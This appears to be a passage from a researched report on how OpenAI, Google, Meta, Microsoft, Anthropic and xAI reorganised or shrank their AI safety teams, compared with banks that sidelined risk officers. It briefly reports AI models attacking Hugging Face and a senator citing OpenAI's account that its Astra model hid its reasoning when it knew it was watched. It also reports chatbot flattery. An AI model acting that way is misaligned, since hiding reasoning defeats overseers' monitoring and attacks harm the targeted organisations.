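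A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had divided the preparedness work among several teams, including teams for evaluations and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group had taken over decisions about risk. Its chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at the company for five years and had led the group for two months. The spokesperson said she was making "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary.

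The group's chair rotates every year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation makes a safety process less dependent on one well-connected person, a weakness that both Sutskever's and Mądry's teams seem to have had. But a chair who will return to an ordinary job within a year has more reason to avoid a fight with executives who want to launch. OpenAI's updated framework explained the group's duties without naming its members, so outsiders could not judge how senior they were. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that, even inside the company, it had been hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

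That same month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. If so, testers had lost much of their access to unreleased models, regardless of who led them. OpenAI told Obsolete that its practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it was not very fair to say the company had reduced testing. It did not give its own figures for testing time.

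In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness. The job offered a base salary of $550,000 plus shares, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The new head would work out how models might cause severe harm, run the tests, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. The job was in Safety Systems, the department under Johannes Heidecke that handled much of OpenAI's safety work. By then Candela had moved again, to lead recruiting.

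The high salary and long list of duties in the advertisement make it unlikely that OpenAI wanted the post to be an empty title. OpenAI also seems to have found drawbacks in spreading the work across teams, because it now wanted one person to bring it together. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, and Altman said the appointment would let him "sleep better tonight". Scandinaro held the job for about five months. Preparedness had a dedicated head for only a little more than half the time between Mądry's reassignment in July 2024 and the end of July 2026.

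### Smaller teams move or dissolve

In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had also moved its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who shaped the models' personality and tried to reduce their flattery, into the much larger Post Training team. The researchers now reported to Max Schwarzer, the head of Post Training, and their founding leader, Joanne Jang, left to start another project inside OpenAI. The company confirmed the changes. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that the work should be closer to the development of the main models.

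If Model Behavior counts as a safety team, it became an embedded one, though much of its work was about making ChatGPT pleasant to talk to. The team also researched flattery, which is a safety problem when a chatbot agrees with a user's delusions. The people who train the model are probably best placed to fix this, but they may also be under pressure to keep users coming back. Nobody has reported whether the team's research on flattery grew or shrank after the move.

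Late in 2025, Andrea Vallone, the head of another safety research team, told colleagues she was leaving. Her team, model policy, worked on issues such as how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis. OpenAI told WIRED that it was looking for a replacement and that the team would report directly to Heidecke in the meantime (*A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*). Her departure therefore shortened the team's reporting line to the company's leadership, but it also removed the person who would have represented the team there.

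In September 2024, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher, would lead the Mission Alignment team. By February 2026, OpenAI had split up the team and given its seven members other roles, the company confirmed in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). Achiam became chief futurist.

How much OpenAI lost depends on what the team's seven members did, and descriptions differ. Platformer wrote that the team existed to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek quoted OpenAI's own description, which said the team worked to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called it the successor to Superalignment. Losing a team that explained the mission to colleagues would weaken OpenAI's safety work less than losing one that did alignment research,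 but either way seven people could not have replaced the 25 on Superalignment.

Achiam, at least, continued with related work. Three months after the split, he testified for OpenAI in Musk v. Altman that he worked on deploying advanced AI safely as chief futurist. He said the company was deeply committed to safety (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). His testimony deserves some weight, because he had spent years on OpenAI's safety staff and once told Musk in person that a race to AGI would be unsafe. But he also had a financial stake in the company, which he put at more than $10 million under cross-examination. In July he told colleagues that he was leaving.

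### Safety moves away from the chief executive

Altman oversaw OpenAI's safety and security teams directly until March 2026. The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities* (2026) reported that he then told staff he was giving this up to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and data centres. Safety moved to the research organisation under Chen. Security, which protects the company's models and systems, moved to Greg Brockman, the president, whose organisation was building the data centres. These details appear in The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that summarised the news, and a later memo from Chen is consistent with them.

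Of all the changes, this one most clearly reduced the safety staff's independence. Heidecke's department was an independent safety team when it answered to Altman, but it now answers to Chen, who runs the research that produces the models. If Heidecke thought a model needed two more months of testing and Chen's researchers wanted to ship it, Chen would now decide, unless one of them appealed to someone above him. But Altman may have been too busy to protect the safety team, and Chen may have been the more attentive manager.

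In July, Zeff, a reporter for Wired, saw a memo in which Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, replaced the departing Heidecke as interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. If Glaese reports to Chen, as her title suggests, the head of safety systems now had two managers between her and the chief executive, up from none about four months earlier.

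In his memo, Chen justified the merger by writing that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Zeff in a statement that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A safety team involved during training can change the model itself, rather than only asking for a delay or a filter once the model is finished. According to TNW, critics of the merger think a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

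Chen's choice of Glaese makes the merger look less like a demotion for the safety teams. Glaese already led alignment research, so the teams got a manager from within the safety function rather than one with a sales target. But she is now responsible for both research progress and safety, and when the two conflict, she has to resolve the conflict herself before anyone above her hears about it.

The memo is good evidence of who reports to whom, because Chen wrote it and OpenAI gave Zeff a matching statement. It is much weaker evidence of whether safety staff got the earlier role. To check that, outsiders would need to know when safety staff received each model before and after July, and what they were able to change.

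Heidecke's reasons for leaving are not public. He left in the same month as Achiam and Agarwal, the former chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. The heads of several commercial departments also left that summer, as OpenAI prepared to go public. One of Axios' sources called the departures an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Because so many people left both the safety and commercial sides of the company, the safety departures alone do not show that OpenAI singled out its safety staff. But OpenAI lost people who knew how its safety process worked just as that process was changing.

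### What changed at Preparedness in August 2026

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but its denial did not contradict much of the underlying story. Both the newspaper and the company say that OpenAI divides the work among leaders by type of risk. OpenAI said these leaders report to the head of safety, Jain, whose title no longer included "interim". Scandinaro is no longer head of Preparedness but remains at OpenAI, where, according to TNW, he studies the implications of AI that can improve itself.

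Accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists and how much of the arrangement was new. According to a correction in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Scandinaro's departure from the post was the only change to the team. On that account, the specialists still work together and only their head has left the post. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI moved responsibilities from one team to senior staff in other teams.

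Brockman's explanation fits the newspaper's version better. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which relays Financial Times reporting, he promised that OpenAI would tie its safety and security work more closely to research and model building. That would be an odd way to describe removing one manager, though he may have been talking about the larger merger in July.

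OpenAI's denial was on the record, while the Financial Times relied at least partly on unnamed people, one of whom spoke of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the story, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn it. Neither side has published organisation charts from before and after July, which would settle most of the argument.

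Even on OpenAI's account, the team lost a leader who could compare risks across subjects. Suppose the cyber leader finds that a model is good at breaking into networks, and the self-improvement leader finds that it can work alone for days. Each result might be tolerable by itself, but together they would mean the model could attack a company over a weekend. The Safety Advisory Group and Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems, are now responsible for combining such findings.

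A reasonable argument for the new arrangement is that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten. TNW pointed this out, and noted that many security organisations have moved their specialists closer to the engineers. TNW also wrote that the decisions now rested with people inside the teams that ship the product. OpenAI's statement contradicts this, since it puts the specialists under the head of safety. If the statement is accurate, they are still in the safety function, although that whole function is now part of research.

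According to press accounts, OpenAI also called the change part of a "streamlining process" before its sale of shares. Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Streamlining is a different reason from integration, because it usually means using fewer people, while a company can integrate safety work by assigning more people to it in more places. OpenAI has not published staff numbers for Preparedness that would show which happened.

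### Signs that safety staff could still slow a release

On 7 August, about a week after the reported end of Preparedness, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. The company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may be the first time a leading lab has committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

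"Critical" is the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework. For cyber risks, it covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI commits in the framework to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*). OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, so a slowdown was arguably consistent with the rule.

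Delaying a leading model while competitors release theirs is expensive, and a company that had stopped listening to its testers probably would not have done it. The slowdown is therefore better evidence of the testers' influence than any memo about integration. It is weaker evidence of their influence under the arrangement that followed Scandinaro, because staff may well have run the crucial tests in July, while he was still in charge. OpenAI has not said who decided on the delay.

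Outside pressure may also have helped. In late July, several experts told Nolan that the models that attacked Hugging Face already seemed to meet the Critical standard. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this, but said it was reviewing an unprecedented incident with outside advisers. Tyler Johnson, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog, thought the models had met the standard but conceded that the framework's wording left room for dispute. OpenAI said Astra had no part in the attack.

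After a short delay, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator who wants to make independent audits of AI compulsory, complained to Altman that by OpenAI's own account the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it knew it was being watched. OpenAI had by then introduced its new monitoring rules, which were strictest for Astra. Four weeks may have been long enough to build the safeguards, or OpenAI may have put the launch date first.

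OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can intervene. When the company created it in May 2024, its members included Altman and several executives, Mądry among them. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The Decoder lists three other members: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Senior managers brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee became more independent of the chief executive in 2024, well before the safety staff moved further from him in the reporting lines.

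Kolter has said that the committee can "request delays of model releases" until certain safeguards are in place (Fortune, 2025). An agreement with California's attorney general also lets him attend the for-profit company's board meetings and see the information the board receives about safety decisions. A committee can hold such powers for years without using them, so a dated list of the releases it had delayed would be much better evidence of its influence.

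OpenAI said in July that the committee was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face incident. In a letter of 9 September, Blumenthal asked when the committee learned of the models' attacks, what part it played in the investigation, and whether OpenAI had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations.

The committee also depends on what managers tell it. Tasha McCauley, who sat on the board that briefly fired Altman in 2023, testified that its members had not been confident they were getting good enough information to make informed decisions. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive them. Kolter's committee has different members and stronger rights to information, but senior managers still brief it, and since July the safety staff's findings have had to pass through more of those managers to reach it.

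### How each step scores

The table scores each step on the five things a safety team's influence depends on. "Loss" and "gain" mark changes that a document, a named person or OpenAI itself supports, and "possible" marks changes that rest on anonymous sources, a disputed report or a promise. Moving a team under the people who build the models counts as a loss in its reporting line, even where the move may have improved its access. None of the reports gives a figure for compute.

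| Step | People | Compute | Access to models and plans | Say over releases | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024: Mądry leaves Preparedness | Founder lost, post refilled | Unknown | Unknown | Possible loss | Unknown |
| October 2024: AGI Readiness ends | Loss | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Loss (no separate team) |
| April 2025: Candela's exit from Preparedness becomes public | Loss (no head for ten months) | Unknown | Possible loss (shorter tests) | Moved to the Safety Advisory Group | Unknown |
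| September 2025: Model Behavior's move becomes public | Leader lost, researchers kept | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Loss (under Post Training) |
| December 2025 to February 2026: OpenAI seeks and hires a head of Preparedness | Gain | Unknown | Unknown | Possible gain (duties in the advertisement) | Within Safety Systems |
| February 2026: Mission Alignment splits up | Team lost, seven people kept | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Loss (no separate team) |
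| March 2026: safety moves under Chen | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Loss |
| July 2026: safety teams move under Glaese | Loss (Heidecke leaves, Jain steps in) | Unknown | Possible gain (promised) | Possible gain (promised) | Loss (another manager in between) |
| August 2026: OpenAI disputes the end of Preparedness | Head lost, specialists kept | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | To the head of safety; whether this is new is disputed |

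## What do similar moves at Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies show?

OpenAI mostly moved its safety staff closer to the people who build its models. Since 2022, Google has moved some safety staff closer to its model builders and others further away, and it presented each move as an improvement. Much less is known about what happened to the work after each move.

### Google's moves from 2022 to 2024

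Google created its Responsible Innovation team in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the Pentagon. The team checked projects against Google's AI principles, a published list of aims and forbidden uses. In 2023 it reviewed more than 500 projects, including the chatbot Bard, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. But most teams did not have to consult it, so its founder, Jen Gennai, had to convince them that an early review was worth their time.

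Google had a separate group of researchers who studied bias and other social harms of AI. In May 2021 it promised to double this group to 200 people, a few months after it had lost both leaders of its ethical AI team in a dispute over a research paper. (Google disputes that it dismissed them over the paper.) Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that Google would not give a timeline or any figures for staff or funding. Alex Hanna, who had left the team that February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Marian Croak, who ran the group, replied that Google was continuing to grow its responsible-AI teams. As with OpenAI's compute pledge, outsiders had no figures to check whether the promise had been kept.

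The researchers also had little say over products. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the group, told Tech Brew that other divisions did not have to get ethics reviews from the group and worked with it only if it could convince them that ethics would improve the product. He named YouTube and Safe Search as exceptions, and thought Google was heading in the right direction overall.

In 2022 Google moved Responsible Innovation into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of the global affairs division, which also handles lobbying and public policy. Google said in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* that it had expanded the team that year and was moving it "for more centralized governance across all Google product areas". A compliance office can see projects from the whole company, and other departments are used to answering its questions, but Google did not say whether product teams now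 had to answer them.

Early in 2024 Gennai, the team's leader, left, and Google moved 90% of the team to trust and safety, which Digital Watch says is also part of global affairs. Google said the move put responsible AI at the centre of its trust and safety work and that the reviews would continue. Employees doubted this, and Google did not explain who would now conduct the reviews. By the five measures used for OpenAI, the team lost its leader but kept nearly all its staff, and how much say it has over releases is unknown.

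Then, in April 2024, Google moved the researchers the other way, from Google Research's responsible-AI teams into DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, that the teams were moving "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that Google was making its launch requirements for AI features more uniform and spending more on tests in which staff try to make a model misbehave. Shortly before the move, Google had stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people because some were historically inaccurate. Fox Business covered the move as part of a larger merger of model-building teams in *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*.

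This seems to address Lemoine's complaint. Researchers who work far from model development have to persuade people they don't know to accept their findings, while those in DeepMind could at least hear about a model before Google finished it. However, Pichai presented the whole reorganisation as a way to work faster, and the researchers now belonged to the organisation that had to deliver the models.

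### Google moves the responsibility team out of DeepMind

On 5 August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, stopped running the lab and became its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced him, reporting to Pichai and overseeing the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. Some staff in London wondered whether Google was completing a shift of power to its California headquarters, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). In the messages announcing the change, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote about accelerating the company's AI work and did not mention the responsibility team.

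Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that this team, about 90 people, was moving from DeepMind to global affairs. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) noted that the Journal's reporter, Erin Woo, had seen the internal email announcing the move. The Journal had also seen discussions on an internal message board. Blueprint for Free Speech, a charity that supports whistleblowers, published the fullest public summary, *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and studied how chatbots affect their users, including their mental health.

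Team members said they feared they would see less of what the Gemini developers were doing and so might not know which questions to ask. They also worried about the independence of their research. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that some feared missing cybersecurity threats in new models. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

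Google denied that the move would harm its safety work. It said many of its teams worked on AI safety, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would help them inform the safety of models and products. The statement, as Blueprint for Free Speech quotes it, does not address the refused transfers.

The email is strong evidence that the move was happening, and Google confirmed it. The objections are weaker evidence of harm, because they were predictions staff made before the move. But staff knew what access they had in DeepMind and how they got it, so their prediction deserves more weight than an outsider's guess.

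Google's own reasoning from 2024 supports them. If responsible-AI staff worked better close to the models, they should work worse when moved away, unless something else had changed. Google could point out that Gemini now runs in Search and many other products, so a team outside DeepMind might be better placed to follow a model into all of them. But the Gemini app, which has more than 950 million monthly users, belongs to DeepMind, the organisation the team was leaving.

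In 2024 Google said it was moving staff closer to the models, and in 2026 it said it was bringing its responsibility teams closer together. Wherever a company puts a team, it will be close to some colleagues and far from others, so Google could have given a similar reason for almost any move, good or bad. Outsiders can therefore learn little from such a reason about whether a move was good.

The change in reporting line is harder to judge than the loss of access. At DeepMind, the testers belonged to an organisation led by Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for delivering Gemini. In global affairs they no longer report up through him, so they may have become an independent safety team by the definition used here. But global affairs has to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, and a study that found chatbots were harming lonely teenagers would make that harder. The staff's worry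 about independence makes more sense if it concerns this conflict of interest rather than Kavukcuoglu.

DeepMind had already mixed safety and policy work. Stanford University's profile *Tom Lue* lists the DeepMind vice-president as overseeing legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. If some of the 90 people worked under him, they already shared a boss with policy staff, and the move changed less than the headlines implied. The accounts of the move don't describe the team's old or new reporting line in enough detail to tell.

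The refused transfers can also be read in two ways. Google kept the team together by refusing them, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up and lost its shared expertise. But Google also stopped the people who cared most about access from keeping it. If many of them resign over the next year, the team will have lost both people and access because of the refusals. Counting how many of the 90 remain, and in which jobs, would help show whether Google consolidated the team or is slowly losing it.

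Google did not move all its safety staff. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team is a separate group, which *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes as DeepMind's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. By the team members' count, DeepMind's alignment and frontier safety teams grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, to between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is included. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team was focusing more on "landing things in production", which suggests that its work was reaching Google's models.

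Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an anonymous summary, adds that safety teams for model behaviour, privacy and security would stay in DeepMind, and that the 90 would keep their access to its compute. The page looks machine-written and cites no source for either claim. If the summary is right, Google separated the people who test for weapons risks from those who work on how the model behaves.

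The effect of the move depends largely on whether the testers can still delay a launch. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), published before the move, says expert reviewers confirm that AI launches meet the company's responsibility standards. That sounds stronger than the voluntary reviews of earlier years, but it is Google's description of its own process. Outsiders have not seen how often reviewers stopped a launch, or whether the same people have the same power in global affairs.

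### Facebook, Microsoft and Meta

A company can lose a team by reassigning its members, as Facebook, now called Meta, did in December 2020. A month after the US presidential election, it dissolved its Civic Integrity team, which worked on election misinformation and political violence, and assigned the members elsewhere. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team who later leaked thousands of internal documents, told the television programme 60 Minutes that this was when she stopped trusting the company to spend what safety required. Guy Rosen, then the vice-president for integrity, replied that Facebook had not disbanded the team but moved it into a larger integrity organisation, so that methods developed for elections could help with subjects such as health.

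An internal Facebook review, which BuzzFeed News published in April 2021, found that staff had judged each group claiming the election was stolen separately and so failed to treat them as one movement. People who work only on elections are more likely to notice such a pattern than people scattered among other teams. But much of the movement grew in November, before Facebook split up its elections team, so the review cannot show that the split caused the failure.

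Microsoft shrank its Ethics and Society team, mostly by moving people to other jobs in the company, before eliminating it. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting in which John Montgomery, a vice-president, told staff that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He said the team was evolving rather than going away. Five months later, Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team.

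Someone watching only for layoffs would have counted seven lost jobs and missed the larger loss in October. The recording is unusually good evidence because it captures an executive giving the reason to the people affected.

Microsoft answered that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. Its later figures fit this, rising from nearly 350 people in May 2023, about a third of them full-time, to more than 400 at the end of the year, over half of them full-time. Former members of Ethics and Society told Platformer that their job had been to show product designers how to apply those rules. A company can add responsible-AI staff and still have nobody doing that job, so the totals address only part of the complaint.

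The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team, which dated from 2019, and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI and that the staff would continue to support responsible development across the company. Moving safety staff into product groups brings them closer to the engineers, but it also gives them a product manager, product deadlines and many other tasks.

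In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Outsiders learned that legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, along with the chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages allowing such conversations mistaken and removed them. The old team might have objected to the rules or approved them too. It had reportedly had little autonomy even before the break-up, which would make this partly a case of decoupling.

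### Anthropic

The public record on Anthropic contains few leaks and few complaints from staff. Most of it comes from Anthropic itself.

Anthropic makes one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for its safety framework. In October 2024, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the job from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Naming a senior person makes it clear whom to blame, and there was no long vacancy like the one at OpenAI's Preparedness team. But Kaplan also helps lead the research that produces the models, so he has the same conflict of interest as Glaese at OpenAI.

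In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the framework and dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It promised regular public reports on risk instead. Kaplan told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors carried on. No safety employee changed jobs because of this, but a tester who wanted to stop a training run could no longer cite the written promise. Anthropic's safety staff may still have as much influence as before, but that influence now depends more on their managers' judgement.

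Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned the same month. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including inside the organisation. He didn't describe a specific decision or say that anyone had taken staff or compute from his team. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. The letter is first-hand evidence that he was uncomfortable, but it is very weak evidence that Anthropic was sidelining its safety staff.

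A month later Anthropic made a change a little like Google's, moving its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, into a new Anthropic Institute with its economists and its researchers on social effects. Jack Clark, a co-founder who had run policy, became head of the institute, and someone else took over public policy. Anthropic described this as an expansion, and it is a milder change than Google's because Clark is now separated from lobbying. Outsiders should still ask, in both cases, whether the testers see new models as early as they used to. Newspapers covered that question at Google because staff objected, but no comparable objections from Anthropic's testers became public when the institute opened.

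### xAI

The little public information about safety staff at Musk's xAI concerns departures and vacancies rather than reorganisations. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people with safety-related jobs had recently announced they were leaving: the head of product safety, the leader of a team on safety in training, and the leader of work on the model's personality. At the time, users of xAI's model, Grok, were making sexualised pictures of real women and children. An unnamed source told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok. xAI later restricted the editing of pictures of real people.

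The three announced their departures on X under their own names, but their reasons are not well documented, and it isn't clear who replaced them. The safety team was already small, so three exits could remove most of its experience, whereas three exits at Google would barely be noticeable.

In February, former employees told The Verge that xAI effectively had no safety organisation left. Musk answered critics on X that safety was everyone's job at his companies, and he mocked safety departments that exist to calm outsiders, the kind Meyer and Rowan described. Even if safety is everyone's job, somebody has to run the test for biological weapons knowledge and have the authority to delay a launch over the result. xAI said in its 2025 safety framework that it intended to appoint an owner for each major risk, but it did not name any, though names would have given outsiders a way to check Musk's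 answer.

### Labs that leak more look worse

The companies in these cases differ in how they treat safety staff and in how much of that treatment becomes public. Suppose two labs each make ten changes that weaken their safety staff. If employees at one lab tell reporters about five of the changes and employees at the other reveal only one, newspaper readers will think the first lab is five times as bad.

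OpenAI is probably the most exposed, because many of its former employees talk to the press and Musk v. Altman put several of them under oath. Google has a huge staff and internal message boards where people argue about management. These boards make leaks easier, but they also show that employees feel able to object in writing. A lab where nobody dares to object would produce fewer bad stories but might be a worse place to raise a safety concern. xAI may have too few safety staff to produce many leaks.

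The source of a story also affects how a single company's decisions look. Google's chief executive announced the April 2024 move in a public note that gave many reasons for it, while the August 2026 move became known through a leaked email and complaints from the people affected. The two moves may have been more alike than they seem, because any staff who disliked the first or welcomed the second are missing from the record.

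For the same reason, the lack of reports that Anthropic sidelines its safety staff is only weak evidence that it treats them better than OpenAI does. The evidence would be stronger if reporters had as many sources at Anthropic as at OpenAI and still found nothing.

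## What happened when banks and aerospace organisations sidelined their risk and safety staff?

Most of what outsiders know about safety staff at AI labs comes from leaks, memos and the companies' own statements. The record is much better for some banks and aerospace organisations, because official investigators read their internal emails after a disaster and, in several cases, questioned managers under oath.

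A bank's closest equivalent to safety staff is its risk staff, who measure how much the bank could lose and set limits on it. An executive called the chief risk officer leads them.

### Risk officers who disagreed with their bosses

Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, lent heavily to home buyers with poor credit. At a management retreat in 2004, a senior executive rallied the staff with the bank's advertising slogan, "The Power of Yes". James Vanasek, the bank's head of risk, spoke next and argued against it. He later told senators that the slogan implied the bank would always find some way to make a loan (Los Angeles Times, *Former WaMu risk officers say warnings were ignored*). He retired in December 2005 (written testimony, *Statement of James G. Vanasek*, 2010).

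His successor, Ronald Cathcart, lost influence while he still held the job. In *Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart* (2010), he told the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that senior managers began to leave him out of important decisions. By February 2008 he was so isolated that he warned a board member he could no longer do his work. The chairman dismissed him within weeks. The bank failed that September, in the largest bank failure in American history.

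The subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, also described staff under Cathcart who had two bosses. The risk officer for home loans reported both to him and to the president of the home loans division, even though her staff were supposed to restrain that division's lending.

The two risk officers and the executives who contradicted them all had reputations to protect. Kerry Killinger, the former chief executive, testified that he had tried to fix the bank's subprime unit and reduce its lending. Steve Rotella, the former president, said executives had worked hard to reduce the risks until the government seized the bank, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu executives testify before Senate, defend their job performance*. The subcommittee mainly blamed the bank's risky loans. Cathcart's exclusion may help explain why the bank kept making them, though the worst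 lending began before he arrived.

At the broker MF Global, the risk officer's job changed. Michael Roseman became chief risk officer in August 2008. Jon Corzine became chief executive in March 2010 and began betting on the debt of troubled European governments. By October those bets were approaching $4 billion, and Roseman raised his concerns with Corzine and others. He testified that they challenged his risk scenarios (CNNMoney, 2012).

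In January 2011 Roseman, who reported to the chief executive, learned that the firm was replacing him. His successor, Michael Stockman, had a contract that required him to report "initially" to the chief operating officer, and otherwise to someone of similar rank, according to American Banker. Press reports after the collapse said that Stockman, unlike Roseman, could not give his view on the wider consequences of a trade, such as whether it might frighten investors. The bets eventually reached $6.3 billion. MF Global went bankrupt in October 2011, with about $1.2 billion of its customers' money missing.

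Roseman told a House subcommittee that his views on risk "certainly played a factor" in his replacement, New Jersey 101.5 reported. One congressman thought MF Global had replaced him with a "yes man", a description that his successor, Stockman, rejected. The firm may also have wanted a risk officer who knew investment banking. *Corzine outlines MF Global's path from broker to bank*, an article from the time, presented Stockman's arrival as part of the firm's move into that business. He had been chief risk officer for the Americas at UBS, a large bank.

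Roseman might not have saved the firm even if he had stayed, because he lost the argument in the autumn of 2010, when he still reported to a higher level.

### Credit Suisse loses its experienced risk managers

A bank can weaken its risk staff while keeping nearly all their posts filled. In March 2021 Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily to bet on a few companies' shares, could not pay what it owed its banks, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and the bank published the resulting *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which drew on more than 80 interviews.

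In 2019 Credit Suisse had 94 managing directors in its risk department. By the end of March 2021, 37 of them had left, most involuntarily. The bank filled the gaps largely by promoting existing staff, so anyone who only counted managing directors would have missed most of the loss.

A smaller risk team worked inside the trading business and dealt with Archegos every day. In January 2017 its American branch had two managing directors, four directors and three vice-presidents. Four years later it had one managing director, four directors, one vice-president and two associates. The branch had lost only one person overall, but most of the people with senior titles now had less experience than had been normal a few years earlier. One witness called this "juniorization". The analyst who covered Archegos was responsible for about 100 clients.

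The team's head died in an accident in February 2020. To replace him, the business chose a sales and marketing manager who had never worked in risk and had looked after Archegos as a client for several years. He remained Archegos's main contact while also being responsible for demanding more collateral from it. When the independent credit-risk staff urged the business to ask for $1 billion, his team accepted $500 million. That September, one of the credit-risk staff wrote to a colleague doubting that the team was still reliable.

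The head of risk for the whole bank could not recall hearing of Archegos until the evening of 24 March 2021, the week Archegos defaulted.

Paul, Weiss thought the remaining staff lacked the "know-how or gravitas" to resist pressure from the business. But the firm declined to speculate whether a different course would have reduced the loss, and its own findings show that understaffing does not fully explain it. The bank's systems had flagged the danger repeatedly. Junior credit-risk staff warned about Archegos's collateral, but their seniors did not support them with any urgency. A larger department with the same seniors might have behaved the same way. Some of the evidence about overwork came from current and former employees, for whom it was a more comfortable explanation than bad judgement.

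### Eight months without a chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, and many people connected the vacancy to the bank's failure in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its 2023 review of the failure, describes a less damning sequence of events. Government bank examiners had concluded that the chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, did not have enough experience for a bank that had grown so large, and the bank agreed. In February 2022, the chief executive told the examiners that he intended to replace her. She left the post in April, and the search for a successor took until December.

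In the meantime a committee of senior risk officers ran the department. Many of them were new, and in August they were "still completing baseline assessments". The bank was trying to strengthen its risk staff, but for those eight months they had no leader in its top management.

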